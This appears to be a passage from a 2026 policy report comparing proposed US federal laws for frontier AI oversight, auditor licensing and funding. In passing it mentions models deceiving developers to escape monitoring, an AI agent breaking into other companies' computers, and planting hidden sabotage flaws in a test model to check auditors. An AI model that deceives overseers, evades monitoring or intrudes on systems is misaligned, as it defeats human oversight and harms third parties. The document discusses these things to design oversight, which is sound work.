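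The next major attempt at preemption offered federal rules in exchange. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

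The draft was weaker than the state laws in some ways. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a reportable incident left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The definition was broader in another way, since it could cover incidents in which nobody had been hurt.

Obernolte and Trahan then turned the part about frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. It would have overridden only new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. In September, a Senate draft again proposed overriding state AI laws, this time while also imposing a duty of care on developers and letting the federal government block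 unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

By December, the leading proposals would no longer override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Congress could therefore create a weak federal regulator without taking away the information California already receives.

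### Three bills to regulate frontier AI

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The table also includes an older proposal to give the Center a basis in law.

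| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model, but set no binding safety standards | Put forward by Trahan; no Republican formally on it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse to approve a model's release | Announced by Schiff on December 3 |
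| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release and limit how fast abilities grow | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | The Center | Evaluate American and foreign models | Not law; also included in the June draft |

The MONITOR Act would replace the informal approvals of summer 2026 with a formal licence. A developer would at least know whose permission it needed, and could probably challenge a refusal in court. But this is the compulsory system David Sacks warned about, and a slow licensing office could delay a harmless model for months.

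The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most knowledge and the most power. Its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they were used internally, which would cover models that a system built around public releases misses. A developer would also be liable for unintended actions its models took against other people. If its agent broke into another company's computers, for example, the developer could not avoid liability by showing that it had not intended the break-in.

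The Center could also require a developer to limit how quickly its models' abilities grow and to keep a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research. No US agency has had that kind of control over frontier AI, and the Center would need to measure models' abilities very accurately to use it fairly.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Earlier in 2026, developers released six frontier models in about three months. At that rate, they would release another 36 before the main rules applied. Until then, the secretary could stop models but would have few new experts to advise him on when to do so, much as in June.

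None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

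### Who would do the testing, and with what money?

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Californian think tank, objects that a law requiring testing before release binds only "in proportion to" the Center's capacity. If the Center has too few testers, it must either delay models it hasn't examined or let them through.

When Congress passes a law creating a regulator, it usually has to provide the money separately, normally every year, so a new office could have extensive powers but almost no staff.

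Government evaluators could cost little by federal standards. IST counts roughly five frontier developers. If the government placed ten evaluators at each, which is a guess at what the SAFE AI Act would need, the 50 evaluators would cost $17.5 million a year at IFP's estimate of $350,000 per expert. That is more than the Center's $10 million appropriation. Finding 50 people with the right skills would be harder than paying them, since that is roughly twice as many people as the Center employs.

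In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced models. The department's laboratories are not bound by federal pay scales. In September 2026, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Writing the Center into law would be a more modest step. The Future of AI Innovation Act would establish it permanently, with a director chosen by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A later administration could not then simply close the Center or give it an entirely different job. But a secretary who can choose the director can probably also dismiss one, so the law might not have kept Collin Burns in the job for longer than the four days he served. A fixed term for the director and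 a duty to publish test results would better protect the Center's independence.

### How licensed auditors would work

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would leave much of the testing to independent verification organisations, private auditors that the government would license to check AI developers. An auditor would have to show that it had suitable staff and methods and no financial stake in the companies it examined. The developer would give the auditor access to its models and records, and the auditor would test the models, check whether the company followed its own safety rules and report what it found. An agency could act on the report, and could withdraw the licence of an auditor that did poor work.

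The main attraction of private auditors is that they can pay market salaries and hire quickly. They could also specialise, with one firm testing for biological risks and another checking how well a company protects its model weights. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants competing verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

An auditor inside a company could learn more than the Center usually does from testing a model over the internet. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would report incidents and track, for example, how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. This is close to what an official who funded the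 work might see. But Anthropic can change its mind, and the plan does not cover its competitors. That is why Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants a law that applies to every company.

IST is less convinced that the country needs a new auditing industry. It says that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. Competition among auditors works best when there are many customers, and here one unhappy developer could take away a fifth of the market.

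### The auditor's fee

The developer would probably pay the auditor, as it will under the Accord. Credit rating agencies show the danger of this arrangement. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and could hire a different agency if they disliked the rating. The agencies gave their highest rating to thousands of securities that later collapsed.

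Congress could reduce this danger by having developers pay for audits without choosing their auditors. Developers could pay into a fund, and the regulator could assign each developer an auditor and replace that auditor every few years. The government would not have to fund the audits, and no auditor would gain a customer by being lenient. Auditors would compete less on price, but an audit would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

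Legal liability would also help, because an auditor that could be sued for careless work would have a reason to be strict. But the fear of a ruinous lawsuit might keep good firms out of the business. IST considers liability for severe harm the hardest part of such a system to define, and the part that would create consequences for breaking the other rules.

### Can a weak agency supervise strong auditors?

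American aviation, which Egan and colleagues hold up as a model, also shows how delegated certification can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration lets some of an aircraft maker's own employees do certification work on its behalf. The agency's staff certified Boeing's 737 MAX without fully understanding a new system that could automatically push the plane's nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The agency had delegated the work to people with the necessary expertise, but no longer had enough expertise itself to notice what they had missed.

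Independent auditors would have less reason than Boeing's employees to protect the company, but they would still need supervision, as financial auditing shows. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 despite years of approved accounts, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Its inspectors review a sample of audits, and in 2023 they found at least one serious deficiency in 46% of them, even though the firms had known for two decades that inspectors might check their work. The board's budget for 2025 was about $400 million, 40 times the Center's, and nearly all of it came from fees on public companies and brokers.

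An AI regulator would have far fewer audits to check and could manage with a much smaller budget. But it would need to repeat some of the auditors' tests itself, because the reported results can be equally reassuring whether a test was careful or careless.

The agency could also train a small model with a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to sabotage certain programs, and see which auditors found it. This would cost little, and auditors that repeatedly missed such flaws could lose their licences. The agency would need someone who knew how to build in the flaws and which ones were worth looking for.
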